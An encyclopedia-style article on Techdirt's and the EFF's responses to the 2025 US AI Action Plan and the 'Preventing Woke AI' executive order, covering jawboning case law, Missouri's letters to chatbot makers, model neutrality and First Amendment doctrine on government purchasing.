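# Techdirt on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and "woke AI" order

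## Techdirt and the dispute over political pressure on chatbots before the order

On July 23, 2025, the White House published "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan" (the Action Plan), a statement of its policy on artificial intelligence. The same day, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" (the order). It bars federal agencies from buying large language models (LLMs), the text-producing AI systems behind chatbots, that fail the government's test of neutrality. Techdirt, an American blog about technology policy, was hostile to both but published two views of the order's legality. Mike Masnick, its editor, called the order stupid but probably constitutional. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, called it an attempt at censorship in an article that Techdirt republished. Their disagreement is part of an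 older dispute about how far officials may pressure private companies over what they say or carry. That dispute had earlier concerned social media, and by the summer of 2025 it had extended to chatbots.

Masnick founded Techdirt in 1997 and also runs the Copia Institute, an affiliated think tank that files briefs in internet-law cases. He has long held that online services have a First Amendment right to decide what they publish. He also defends Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields them from most liability for what other people post. In April 2026 posts on *Mike Masnick's Techdirt Profile*, he was still objecting to verdicts against Meta and YouTube that treated editorial choices as product defects, and arguing that users and parents should have their own controls instead of one standard for everyone. He is also wary of AI regulation. In the 2024 Techdirt post *Congressional Witness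 Claims ChatGPT Won't Write Poems Praising Jim Jordan*, he had "lots of concerns" about the Biden administration's approach. He took AI bias seriously in hiring and prison sentencing, but doubted that anyone could engineer it away, since every method is unfair to some people.

### The law on jawboning

Jawboning is informal government pressure on a private company to change what it says or carries. In *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning*, the law professor Genevieve Lakier (2026) describes officials appealing to a news organisation's civic responsibility, taking benefits away from businesses whose speech they dislike, threatening or opening investigations, and criticising companies in public. Some of this is ordinary politics, because officials may voice their opinions, but it becomes unconstitutional when it amounts to coercion.

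The Supreme Court's starting point on informal government pressure on speech is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission for protecting the young from indecent reading could not ban books or prosecute sellers, so it wrote to distributors. Its letters listed objectionable titles, thanked the distributor in advance for cooperating, and mentioned that the commission recommended obscenity prosecutions to the state's attorney general. Local police also received the lists, and an officer would visit the distributor to ask what he had done about them. One wholesaler stopped selling the listed books. The Court held that this was a system of censorship, even though no one had formally banned anything, because people do not lightly ignore a veiled threat of prosecution.

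*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) concerned an official with real regulatory power, Maria Vullo, who ran New York's financial regulator. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, she urged insurers and banks to reconsider their ties to the NRA, the gun-rights lobby. The NRA alleged that she also privately told executives at Lloyd's of London that she would be lenient about unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that these allegations, if true, made out a First Amendment violation, and left the question of their truth to later proceedings.

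The test in *Vullo* is whether an official's conduct, seen in context, could reasonably convey a threat of adverse government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Judges consider the official's wording and tone, whether the official has authority over the recipient, whether the recipient took the message as a threat, and whether it mentioned bad consequences. No single factor decides the case. Some of the insurance was unlawful under New York law, and Vullo could penalise those violations, but she could not use that power to punish or suppress the NRA's advocacy.

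*Murthy v. Missouri*, which the Court decided a month later, produced no comparable rule. The case began in May 2022 as *Missouri v. Biden*, when the attorneys general of Missouri and Louisiana accused federal officials of pushing social media companies to suppress posts on COVID-19, elections and other subjects. In July 2023 a district judge, Terry Doughty, issued an injunction barring much of the government from discussing content with the platforms. An appeals court threw out nine of its ten provisions, and the Supreme Court reversed the rest 6–3 in June 2024.

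The Court decided the case on standing, which requires plaintiffs to show an injury traceable to the defendant and, if they want an injunction, a substantial risk that it will happen again. DiResta (2026) explains in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don't—Establish* that Justice Amy Coney Barrett found that the platforms had their own reasons to moderate and often used their own judgment. Only one plaintiff could "eke out" a link between past removals and the government, and she could not show that more were coming. The majority called many of Doughty's findings clearly erroneous, but it did not rule on whether any official had coerced a platform.

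Masnick had been saying for some time that the record was bad. DiResta (2025), in *Speech, Coercion, and the Myth of the Censorship Regime*, credits him with working "painstakingly" through evidence that few news outlets examined, and with finding a pattern of misrepresentation in it. The best-known example is a furious email in which Rob Flaherty, a White House aide, demanded an answer the same day. Doughty read it as a threat about content moderation, but Flaherty was complaining that the president's Instagram account was losing followers because of a technical fault. DiResta worked at the Stanford research centre that the plaintiffs accused of acting as a front for the government, so she is not neutral, but the Supreme Court's list of factual errors supports her account of the record.

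Techdirt's later post *The Missouri v. Biden 'Settlement' Is A Fake Victory* overstates *Murthy* by treating it as a finding that the censorship did not happen. The ruling was narrower, resting on a failure to trace particular removals to particular officials. The three dissenters thought the evidence showed a "successful campaign of coercion", as quoted by the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE). In a September 2025 letter to Congress, which DiResta discusses, Google said Biden officials had pressed it over content that broke none of its rules. Google also said it had resisted and kept setting its own policies, which fits Barrett's account better than Doughty's.

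The post's account of how the case ended is better supported. In March 2026 the Trump administration, which had inherited the case as defendant, settled with the plaintiffs. Under the resulting decree, three federal health and cybersecurity bodies agreed not to threaten five social media platforms over the plaintiffs' own posts. Missouri's current attorney general, Catherine Hanaway, announced in *Missouri Leads In First Amendment Victory* that the decree "acknowledges" censorship under Biden. DiResta answers that the passage Hanaway quotes only recites what the plaintiffs had alleged, and the parties specified in the decree that it should not be read as an admission. Officials may still tell a platform that a post is false, as long as they don't make a threat.

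Another Techdirt post describes the kind of evidence that was missing in *Murthy*. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, sued two members of Trump's cabinet over the removal of a Facebook group and a phone app that documented immigration raids. Pam Bondi, then attorney general, had told Fox News that her department demanded the removal of a related app "and Apple did so". A statement like that makes traceability much easier for a plaintiff to show, although a court would still have to weigh the officials' claim that they were protecting agents from violence.

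### Free speech as a political cause

The dispute extended to chatbots in February 2024, when a House subcommittee chaired by Jim Jordan, an Ohio Republican, held a hearing on AI as a threat to the First Amendment. Its premise was that the federal government was paying for AI censorship tools, which Masnick dismissed as false. Greg Lukianoff, the head of FIRE, testified that bias was his chief worry about AI. In an example he called comical, he said ChatGPT had refused his organisation's request for a poem on why Jordan was the best politician in the country.

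Masnick typed in the same request and got a poem. The staff of Stacey Plaskett, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, had also gotten one, and she tried to read it aloud seven minutes after Lukianoff spoke, while Jordan repeatedly told her to enter it into the record instead. This does not prove Lukianoff wrong, since a chatbot can refuse a request on one try and grant it on the next. But Masnick's legal argument in the Techdirt post did not depend on the poem. He wrote that a private service may decline to write about anybody, and that a developer would have a free-speech right to build a chatbot that praised one party and mocked the other. On that view, the government has no say over the political slant of a private company's model.

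Republican officials were meanwhile describing government pressure on speech as a grave wrong. Andrew Bailey, who became Missouri's attorney general in 2023 and took over the suit against Biden, called Doughty's ruling "a huge win for the right to freely speak", Reason (2023) reported. His predecessor Eric Schmitt, who had filed the case and was by then a U.S. senator, told a Senate hearing that the Biden White House had been "pressuring, bullying, threatening, jawboning big tech". On January 20, 2025, Trump signed an executive order, "Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship", which forbids federal officials from unconstitutionally abridging Americans' speech. Trump also told the US attorney general to investigate the previous four years and recommend remedies. The Missouri Attorney General's *Consent Decree* (2026) includes this instruction in the background to the settlement.

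In March 2025, Jordan wrote to 16 AI companies, including Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, asking for all their communications with the Biden administration about moderating or suppressing content, according to the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*. The Benton Institute describes letters seeking documents, a milder step than the subpoenas that press accounts sometimes call them. Elon Musk's company xAI was not on the list. Jordan said he was worried that officials had pressed AI developers to change their products' output.

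### The Missouri letters

Four months later, Bailey also pressured four of those 16 firms. On July 9, 2025, his office wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about a test by MRC Free Speech America, part of the conservative Media Research Center. The group had asked OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Meta AI, Microsoft's Copilot, xAI's Grok and the Chinese model DeepSeek to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. Adi Robertson reported in The Verge's *A Republican state attorney general is formally investigating why AI chatbots don't* that Grok and DeepSeek apparently put Trump first.

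The letter to Microsoft, Bailey (2025), argues that a chatbot working from objective facts could not have ranked Trump last, because he moved the American embassy in Israel to Jerusalem, signed the Abraham Accords between Israel and several Arab states, and has Jewish relatives. The letter then invokes the Missouri Merchandising Practices Act, the state's law against deceptive selling. It argues that companies present their chatbots to Missourians as neutral finders of fact, and that this is false advertising if their answers are slanted.

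Two steps in this argument are weak. A ranking from best to worst is an opinion, even when facts inform it, and the tester had asked for one. The letter also quotes no advertisement or statement in which Microsoft promised neutrality. The line about chatbots that "simply ferret out facts" is Bailey's own wording, in a sentence about what "we're supposed to believe".

Bailey added a second threat, that biased answers might take Microsoft "out of the 'safe harbor' of immunity provided to neutral publishers in federal law". He evidently meant Section 230, which has no neutrality requirement. A service that moderates with an obvious political bias is still protected for what its users post. The Missouri Attorney General's press release, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, makes a better argument, that the immunity covers platforms that host other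 people's content and a chatbot's answer is arguably the company's own. Lawyers disagree about that, but if it is right, the company has no immunity for any of its chatbot's answers, and Bailey could not take it away as a penalty for the answer he objected to.

He asked each company whether it had ever designed its algorithms to disfavour anyone for their politics, or had reason to believe that they did so in practice. He also wanted all documents on suppressing or down-ranking any "input" to produce a curated response, and all records of the rationale, training data, weighting and design behind Trump's ranking. Robertson noted that the request could cover nearly everything a company has on how it trained its model. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency, in The Forward's *After AI chatbots rank Trump low on antisemitism, Missouri's top lawyer threatens*, gave the deadline as July 23, the day Trump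 signed the order. In the Microsoft letter, he set no such date but asked for answers at the company's "earliest convenience", and for a call if they would take more than 30 days, a period that would have ended on August 8.

Techdirt covered the letters under the headline "Any AI That Doesn't Praise Donald Trump Might Be 'Consumer Fraud'", according to a post by General_Effort, a user of the forum Lemmy. The Verge credits Techdirt with pointing out that, according to the website that ran the test, Copilot had declined to rank the presidents at all. Bailey's own documents are inconsistent. His letter to Microsoft says that three chatbots put Trump last, "including Microsoft's own Copilot", and that one refused to answer, but his press release names the three as ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini. Since Grok and DeepSeek both produced rankings, the chatbot that refused must have been Copilot, so Bailey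 had threatened Microsoft over an answer its product did not give.

### Was it hypocrisy?

Bailey defended the letters as consumer protection. "If AI chatbots are deceiving consumers through manipulated 'fact-checking,'" he said in the press release, that may well violate Missouri law. He also presented the letters as a continuation of *Missouri v. Biden*. The consumer protection argument has some merit. States may punish false advertising, and a company that sold a chatbot as politically neutral while secretly tuning it against one party would face serious legal risk under an ordinary consumer statute. Bailey also asked for voluntary answers, though he could have used a civil investigative demand, which compels a company to hand over documents. The Missouri Attorney General had used one in a separate inquiry into Google and Meta.

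Under *Vullo*, though, a valid statute does not excuse an official who uses it to pressure companies over speech. Lakier made this point about Bailey's letters when she spoke to Casey Newton for Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*. Bailey's power to enforce consumer law, she said, did not allow him to threaten an investigation in order to change how a product talks about Trump or ranks him. Most of the *Vullo* factors point the same way. Bailey had authority over the companies, he named two penalties, and his tone was accusatory throughout. His press release made the purpose clear by calling for pushback against "this new wave of censorship targeted at our President". It is uncertain how the companies took the letters; OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft either declined to comment to Newton or did not reply.

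FIRE, whose leader had complained to Congress about ChatGPT's politics the year before, firmly opposed Bailey. Its article *Why we shouldn't let the government hit mute on AI speech* accused him of turning protected political speech into grounds for a fraud investigation, and called it a striking irony that he had represented Missouri in *Murthy*. Kazaryan and Haek of The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, cited Missouri's own complaint, which had accused Biden's officials of using "threats of adverse government action" to silence disfavoured views. They wrote that Bailey now appeared to be attempting the same thing.

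Bailey's defenders could reply that he had never wanted government to stay out of the matter. In 2023 and 2024 he led 20 states in supporting Texas and Florida laws that limit what social media companies may take down, which he described as a fight against censorship. On this view, the state should stop the companies from censoring users. FIRE had already criticized officials who object to government meddling while supporting such laws, in a brief covered in Reason's *FIRE Highlights the Blatant Hypocrisy of State Officials Who Decry Government Meddling*. In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected the underlying theory that a platform's choices about its feed are not speech. Techdirt's *Missouri AG Thinks Supreme Court Ruling Lets Him Control Social Media Moderation* accused Bailey of misreading that decision as a victory.

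Even on its own terms, the reply does not apply to chatbots. The people in *Missouri v. Biden* said that platforms had removed or buried their posts. Nobody in the chatbot case had lost a post or an account, and Bailey said the president had been censored because of an unfavourable answer to a question about him. The charge of hypocrisy is therefore fair against Bailey, but not yet against the Trump administration, whose January 2025 order binds federal officials and not a state attorney general.

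Bailey's letters could have been lawful if a chatbot's output is not speech in the constitutional sense. FIRE notes that judges are already considering this question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit against a maker of companion chatbots. It warns that if courts decide the output is not speech, officials could dictate what models say instead of hinting at it. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that words are speech even when a machine puts them together and even when they do harm. Nearly every objection to the letters assumes that this is correct.

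No lawsuit followed, according to FIRE. Bailey left office later in 2025 for a senior post at the FBI, and Hanaway succeeded him. Bailey's earlier investigation of Media Matters, a liberal watchdog that had reported on advertisements beside Nazi content on Musk's platform X, had gone further. Media Matters went to court, and a judge blocked the investigation in August 2024, as Techdirt's *Judge Blocks Missouri AG's Elon-Inspired Censorial Vindictive 'Investigation' Into Media Matters* (2024) recounts. None of the four AI companies is known to have gone to court over the chatbot letters.

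FIRE believes the threat "no doubt" pressured OpenAI to revise its model's answers, but it gives no example of an answer that changed. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, thought such letters could work without a lawsuit, because a demand for documents may turn up embarrassing emails and because companies would rather placate officials than fight them. She told Newton that "the formal rule doesn't matter" if the political incentives are to appease.

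## What the plan and the order say, and Techdirt's verdict on them as policy

Two weeks after Bailey wrote to the four companies, the White House took up a similar complaint. Bailey had threatened to investigate, but the order uses the government's power as a customer. The government is tech's biggest buyer, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). In the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), Trump concedes that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models" sold in the private market, but argues that it has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology.

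### What the order requires

The order names one such ideology, "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), and defines it broadly. Under the order, DEI in AI includes distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how races and sexes appear in a model's output, and discriminating by race or sex. Most buyers would object to a model that did those things, but the definition also covers the "incorporation of concepts" such as critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias and systemic racism. Scholars study and dispute some of these concepts, and it is unclear whether a model that only explained one would count as incorporating it.

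Trump gives three examples without naming the models. One model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings when users asked for pictures of them. Another refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for people of other races. In the third case, a model told a user not to "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

The first example matches a well-known failure of Google's Gemini in 2024. Google executives apologised, and the company said Gemini had overcorrected for diversity, including in "cases that should clearly not show a range", according to WBHM's *Trump’s new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies*. Two White House officials, AI "czar" David Sacks and adviser Sriram Krishnan, made preventing such episodes a focus.

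The order allows agencies to buy only LLMs developed in line with two Unbiased AI Principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find them.

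That exception could make the order much milder than its title suggests. Vendors may show that they are open about ideological judgments by disclosing the model's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user types anything), specifications, evaluations or similar documents. Where practicable, the government should avoid demanding the model's weights (its trained parameters). On a generous reading, a company could keep a chosen slant as long as it told the customer. But the exception applies to judgments that developers build in, the sentence about manipulated answers has no exception, and disclosure does not satisfy the truth-seeking principle. Agencies therefore have a lot of room to be strict or lenient.

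The order gave the White House's Office of Management and Budget until November 20, 2025, 120 days, to issue guidance. The guidance had to account for technical limitations and let vendors comply in different ways. It also had to list factors for agencies to weigh when deciding whether to apply the principles to LLMs they build themselves, or to AI models that are not LLMs. The office was to make exceptions "as appropriate" for national security systems. Agencies then had 90 days to adopt their own procedures.

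Every federal contract for an LLM signed after the guidance must require the model to comply. If the model does not comply, the vendor gets a reasonable period to fix the problem. If the agency then ends the contract for non-compliance, it must charge the vendor for decommissioning the model. The order does not define or cap that cost, which could be large if an agency has built the model into its other software. Agencies must also add these terms to existing contracts where practicable. The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government.

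### Masnick's article

Masnick responded soon after the release in Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Incredibly Stupid*. He had expected the Action Plan to be much worse. He began with what he liked, agreeing that the patchwork of state AI laws is a mess and that 50 different approaches are a real problem for innovation.

The plan's section on red tape, as reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), focuses more on how burdensome state laws are than on how much they differ. It tells agencies to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding AI-related funding, and to limit that funding where the state's rules might make it less effective. It also says the federal government should not interfere with "prudent laws" that are not unduly restrictive. The Senate had recently voted 99–1 against a moratorium on state AI regulation, and EPIC's *Trump's AI Action Plan Misses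 the Mark* (2025) says the funding condition contains elements of that moratorium.

Other critics found the condition too vague. Georgetown Law pointed out that "not unduly restrictive" is open to interpretation. One critic in Engadget's *Everyone's a loser in Trump's AI Action Plan* imagined Colorado schools losing technology money because they planned to teach students about AI and the state had a law against algorithmic discrimination.

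Masnick did not discuss the funding condition in July. He made his position clearer in December 2025, after Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025), he still "mostly" agreed that a single federal solution would be better, but said Congress had to pass it. He wrote that an executive order is a memo to federal employees and cannot cancel a state's law. He also thought the strategy could backfire, because if courts accepted the administration's argument about interstate commerce, they might also have to strike down Republican states' laws against "Big Tech censorship".

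In the July article, Masnick also called the plan's support for open-weight models smart policy. Anyone may download and modify the trained parameters, or weights, of these models. According to the plan, startups can use them without depending on one provider, businesses and governments often have sensitive data they cannot send to an outside vendor, and researchers need the weights for rigorous experiments. Masnick had feared that cronyism would lead the administration to abandon open models, which he considered necessary to avoid lock-in to a few giant systems.

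According to Interconnects, an AI newsletter, this was a change from Biden's executive order on AI, which barely addressed open models except to include them in pre-release testing if their training used enough computing power. A later report from a Biden-era agency was much more positive about open models. The Action Plan's own measures are modest, and include better access to computing power for startups and academics, and meetings to encourage smaller businesses to adopt open models. Developers still decide whether to release their models' weights.

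Masnick was also glad to see no mandatory licensing scheme. But less than a year later, in June 2026, the government forced Anthropic to turn off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models and made OpenAI limit the release of GPT 5.6. In *ai policy*, Techdirt's page of posts on the subject, Masnick called this "a much dumber and much worse version" of what the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had accused Biden of doing when they backed Trump.

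Masnick's objections in July 2025 were mostly to the order. He called the framing of "woke AI" "pure culture war nonsense dressed up as policy". He argued that every AI system contains some assumptions and values, because it reflects its training data and its developers' choices. In his view, officials who demand an unbiased AI are therefore asking for the bias they prefer. He quoted Elizabeth Nolan Brown of Reason, who predicted that people would not trust tools they knew a particular administration had shaped. Masnick proposed more open models, which users could adjust themselves so that no company or government had full control.

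He also claimed that a ban on "woke" models would limit the use of open ones, but he did not explain why. The order never mentions open-weight models, and their developers already publish the weights, which is more than the order requires. His claim can still be defended, because the order relies on a vendor who signs a contract and pays if the model has to be removed. An agency that downloads a free model may have no such vendor, and someone may have changed the model's slant since its release.

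Masnick called the practical consequences "incredibly stupid". Agencies would have to spend time and money deciding whether models were sufficiently "non-woke", and he pitied the official who would have to analyse how much historical accuracy an AI needs when asked about the Civil War. He thought vendors would either build "MAGA-compliant" versions that gave different answers depending on who was asking, or avoid federal contracts. Either would make the government less effective and the market less efficient.

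Vendors face a less stark choice than this. Masnick quoted the two principles from the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which leaves out the passages on disclosure, technical limitations and latitude for vendors. Under the order's full text, some companies might comply by handing over documents without changing their models. A company could also make a separate federal version, because the contract terms cover only the model the agency buys. The Action Plan's wording is broader. It recommends contracting only with developers who ensure that "their systems" are free from "top-down ideological bias", and those systems could include models they sell to everyone else.

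Masnick then discussed copyright, which the plan had not covered but Trump had raised in remarks. Trump said that nobody could run a successful AI program if they had to pay for every article or book it learned from, and that China was not paying. Masnick agreed with the basic principle. He thinks training should generally count as fair use, the exception in copyright law that allows some copying without permission, because a different rule would threaten "the right to read". But he did not accept China's conduct as a reason, and he wanted the government to look for ways to support creators without destroying fair use.

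He concluded that the plan's net effect would probably be negative. It would waste government resources, confuse the market and probably make the United States less competitive. Other commentators were more favorable. The blogger thezvi, in *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, found the proposals "far superior to the rhetoric". R Street's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* praised the plan's light touch but called its provision on ideological bias unnecessary regulation.

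R Street and Masnick thus disagree more about how much that provision matters than about the provision itself. Masnick's negative overall verdict is hard to justify from his own article, because almost everything he counts against the plan comes from the order. He does not discuss the plan's proposals on job training, scientific data or evaluating AI systems, which any overall verdict would have to consider.

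### Whether a model can be neutral

Masnick's claim that every model is biased is hard to dispute if bias means that a developer has made choices. Developers select the training data and decide when the model should answer, hedge or refuse. ChinaTalk's *Trump's AI Action Plan*, though largely favourable to the plan, raised a similar doubt, asking whether declaring a model objectively true was "itself a social engineering agenda".

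Even if no model is perfectly neutral, some can be more biased than others, and a buyer can reasonably reject one with a consistent slant. Anyone can check Gemini's images of the Founding Fathers against the historical record, and Google agreed that they were wrong. The administration's case is strongest here, because a government that serves people of every party has good reason to care whether its chatbots give slanted answers, especially if the slant comes from an instruction the buyer never saw. The disclosure provision addresses that problem directly. In principle it also covers a slant to the right, since the order forbids developers to build in hidden "partisan or ideological judgments" of any kind.

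The evidence for the size of the problem is much weaker. Neither the order nor the White House fact sheet estimates how often models give slanted answers, or describes a case in which one misled a federal agency. Two of the order's three examples are about pictures, although it defines an LLM as a model that produces natural-language responses. Masnick cites no measurements either, but his argument depends less on them because it is mainly about what neutrality could mean.

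That argument is more convincing for questions that facts cannot settle. An official applying the truth-seeking principle could mistake an opinion for a fact, as Bailey had done with the ranking of presidents. Brookings described the order's ideological filter as "largely undefined", which leaves officials to supply much of the standard themselves. Trump gave little sign that they would be even-handed. Michigan Public (2025) reported that at the signing he promised AI that pursues "truth, fairness and strict impartiality", but also said that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models.

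A former official quoted in Route Fifty's *Trump’s order to remove ‘woke’ AI from government may have ‘downstream impacts’* (2025) saw a conflict between the order and the Action Plan. The order prioritizes scientific inquiry, while the plan tells the National Institute of Standards and Technology to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its AI risk framework. The official thought this suggested removing such material from the data that models learn from or look up, which would "almost certainly introduce biases". The official inferred a lot from an edit to a voluntary guide on managing risk, but it is odd to ask for scientific objectivity while removing references to climate change from official advice.

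### EFF on bias and accuracy

Tori Noble and Kit Walsh wrote an article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2025) that Techdirt also ran as *President Trump’s War On “Woke AI” Is A Civil Liberties Nightmare*. They treat much bias as error that developers can reduce, whereas Masnick treats bias as unavoidable.

Noble and Walsh explain that a model learns patterns from its training data, so it will also learn any discrimination the data reflect. Their first example is predictive policing, software that forecasts where crime will happen. If police have patrolled Black neighbourhoods too heavily, the arrest records will overstate how much of the crime happens there, and software trained on those records will often recommend still more policing. They add that LLMs recommend more convictions, harsher sentences and less prestigious jobs for people of colour.

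Noble and Walsh also cite figures on AI-generated images. People with darker skin appeared in 80 percent of the pictures of inmates made by Stable Diffusion, an image generator, although people of colour are less than half of the US prison population. More than 90 percent of AI-generated pictures of judges showed men, although 34 percent of real judges are women. They give no date or sample size for these figures, and the first comparison is between skin tone and racial categories, which are not the same thing. Like the order's Gemini example, the figures concern pictures, so they are weak evidence about the text models that agencies must now test.

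Noble and Walsh conclude that biased models are "just worse models", and that reducing errors caused by bias makes them more accurate. This is persuasive when there is a right answer, as in a prediction about crime, though the Gemini episode shows that a correction can go too far and create new errors. In other cases there is no agreed target. For example, knowing how many judges are women doesn't settle whether pictures of judges should match today's proportion. Attempts to reduce bias therefore also involve the unavoidable choices Masnick describes.

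EFF says the order would force developers to undo such attempts. The order's wording partly supports this fear. "Manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" could describe an adjustment that makes pictures of judges more realistic, and a cautious company might drop the adjustment to protect a contract. But the order also counts discrimination by race or sex as a form of DEI, so an agency could use it to reject a model that marked down Black job applicants. So Noble and Walsh exaggerate when they write that the Action Plan is "all but requiring the use of biased models".

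Noble and Walsh are more concerned about government use. A biased model can do far more damage when officials use it to make decisions about people's freedom, money, health care and housing than it can in casual conversation. The plan calls for agencies to use much more AI, while the administration has rolled back Biden-era safeguards that EFF already considered weak. Noble and Walsh want strong rules to stop agencies from buying biased tools. The administration also wants the government to screen models for bias before buying them, but it disagrees with Noble and Walsh about which biases matter.

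Noble and Walsh also expect harm outside government, because health care companies and landlords increasingly use commercial models to make decisions about people. They say 60 percent of Americans get information from LLMs. The order applies only to what agencies buy, so this wider harm depends on whether companies seeking federal contracts also change the models they sell to everyone else.

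## Whether the order is unconstitutional pressure

The two Techdirt articles disagree about the law. Masnick wrote in July 2025 that the order "probably isn't a First Amendment violation", because it only stops the government from using a model that officials consider too woke. Noble and Walsh, in the EFF article that Techdirt republished, called it "a blatant attempt to censor the development of LLMs". But Noble and Walsh accept that the government may choose to buy only services that reflect its own views, and Masnick thinks forcing AI systems to reflect the administration's worldview would be a clearer violation. The articles differ on whether the order only limits what agencies buy or also pushes companies to change what they offer everyone else.

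### The library case

Masnick cited one precedent, *United States v. American Library Association* (2003). Congress had required public libraries that took federal money for internet access to install filters against obscene images, child pornography and images harmful to minors. A lower court struck down the requirement, partly because the filters also blocked a lot of innocent material, but the Supreme Court reversed, with three justices dissenting. Chief Justice William Rehnquist treated filtering as a "collection decision", as Corn-Revere (2003) explains in *United States v. American Library Association*. He reasoned that libraries had always chosen which books to stock and had not traditionally stocked pornography, so Congress could subsidise internet access on similar terms.

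The order is easier to defend than the library law in one respect. An agency that picks a chatbot for its own staff is deciding for itself what to acquire, whereas Congress attached terms to decisions that local librarians would otherwise have made.

In other respects the case is weak support. Rehnquist wrote for only four of the nine justices, and Corn-Revere called the decision's value as a precedent "questionable". Justice Anthony Kennedy, who agreed with the outcome, relied on adults being able to have the filter turned off on request. The filters blocked pornography, while the order singles out political ideas. Masnick is right that the government can put "some content-based restrictions" on the use of federal funds, but courts are usually much more suspicious when officials favour one side of an argument than when they exclude a whole subject. The libraries were also public bodies,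 while an AI company is a private business with its own First Amendment rights.

### Government speech

Masnick could have relied on the government speech doctrine, which lets the government take sides when it speaks for itself. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, did so in the Lawfare podcast *Renée DiResta and Alan Rozenshtein on the 'Woke AI' Executive Order* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and DiResta, 2025). He argued that if the government may have a viewpoint when it speaks, it may also have one when it buys things for its own use. He relied mainly on *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), in which the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the government could fund family-planning services on condition that they did not include abortion counselling, even though such counselling is protected speech.

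Barthold (2026), whose TechFreedom paper *AI + 1A* defends chatbot output as speech, concedes that the order "just might be constitutional" because it covers models the government itself uses. He cites *Pleasant Grove City v. Summum* (2009), in which the Court let a city decide which donated monuments to display in its park. The comparison works well for a chatbot that answers the public's questions on an agency's website, since people would reasonably take its answers as the agency's own. It works less well for a tool that helps an analyst summarise documents, but the agency can still argue that it is choosing the product most useful for its work.

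Rozenshtein also defended the order's disclosure terms. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies say things, but courts let it require companies to disclose some factual, uncontroversial information in commerce, such as food ingredients. He thought a system prompt met that standard, and that a buyer could reasonably ask to see it anyway.

### Conditions that reach beyond the contract

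Noble and Walsh argue that the government may not use its buying power "to influence what services and information are available to the public". They cite no case, but the closest support is the rule against unconstitutional conditions, which are terms attached to a government benefit that make the recipient give up a constitutional right. The leading modern example is *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013). Congress had offered money to private groups fighting HIV abroad, on the condition that they not spend it on promoting prostitution and that they explicitly oppose prostitution. Some of the groups worked with prostitutes and did not want to censor their discussions of how to fight the disease.

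The Court struck down the second condition. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society*, Chief Justice John Roberts distinguished conditions that define what the government is paying for from those that use the money to regulate speech outside the programme. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, found this distinction too vague. He thought the government was merely choosing suitable partners, and that a group could always refuse the money.

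Under Roberts's distinction, the government may specify the model it buys but may not make a company give all its other customers the same model. The order's contract terms are permissible under this distinction, but the Action Plan's broader wording about developers' "systems" might not be. Rozenshtein said there had been concern before the release that the order would cover companies' public models, which would have been "a huge deal".

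Noble and Walsh therefore need to show that the order affects public models even though it does not mention them. They argue that lucrative contracts can lead companies to add features or biases that "often roll down to the user". This argument is plausible as economics but too broad as a legal rule. A customer as large as the federal government influences the market whenever it sets a specification. The Court has not held that every such influence violates the First Amendment, and the condition in the HIV case was an express demand.

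Rozenshtein accepted that large effects on the public's chatbots could support a First Amendment claim, but he did not expect them. He said a company can cheaply give federal customers a different system prompt, while steering the underlying model towards a particular ideology is hard. The Brennan Center's *How Trump's AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) predicted instead that a student researching climate change with ChatGPT would get answers similar to those an Environmental Protection Agency employee would get. The effect on the public probably depends on how a company complies. Separate prompts are cheap, but a company that changes its training data has a strong financial reason to sell everyone the same model.

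### Contractors who offend their customers

Companies that already have government contracts have more protection than companies that want them. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a Kansas county's commissioners had ended a trash hauler's contract, allegedly in retaliation for his criticism of them at meetings and in local newspapers. The U.S. Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that the First Amendment protects contractors from such retaliation. The contractor must prove that his speech motivated the decision, and the government can still win by showing that it would have ended the contract anyway. Judges must also weigh the contractor's speech against the government's interests as a customer, giving the government considerable deference.

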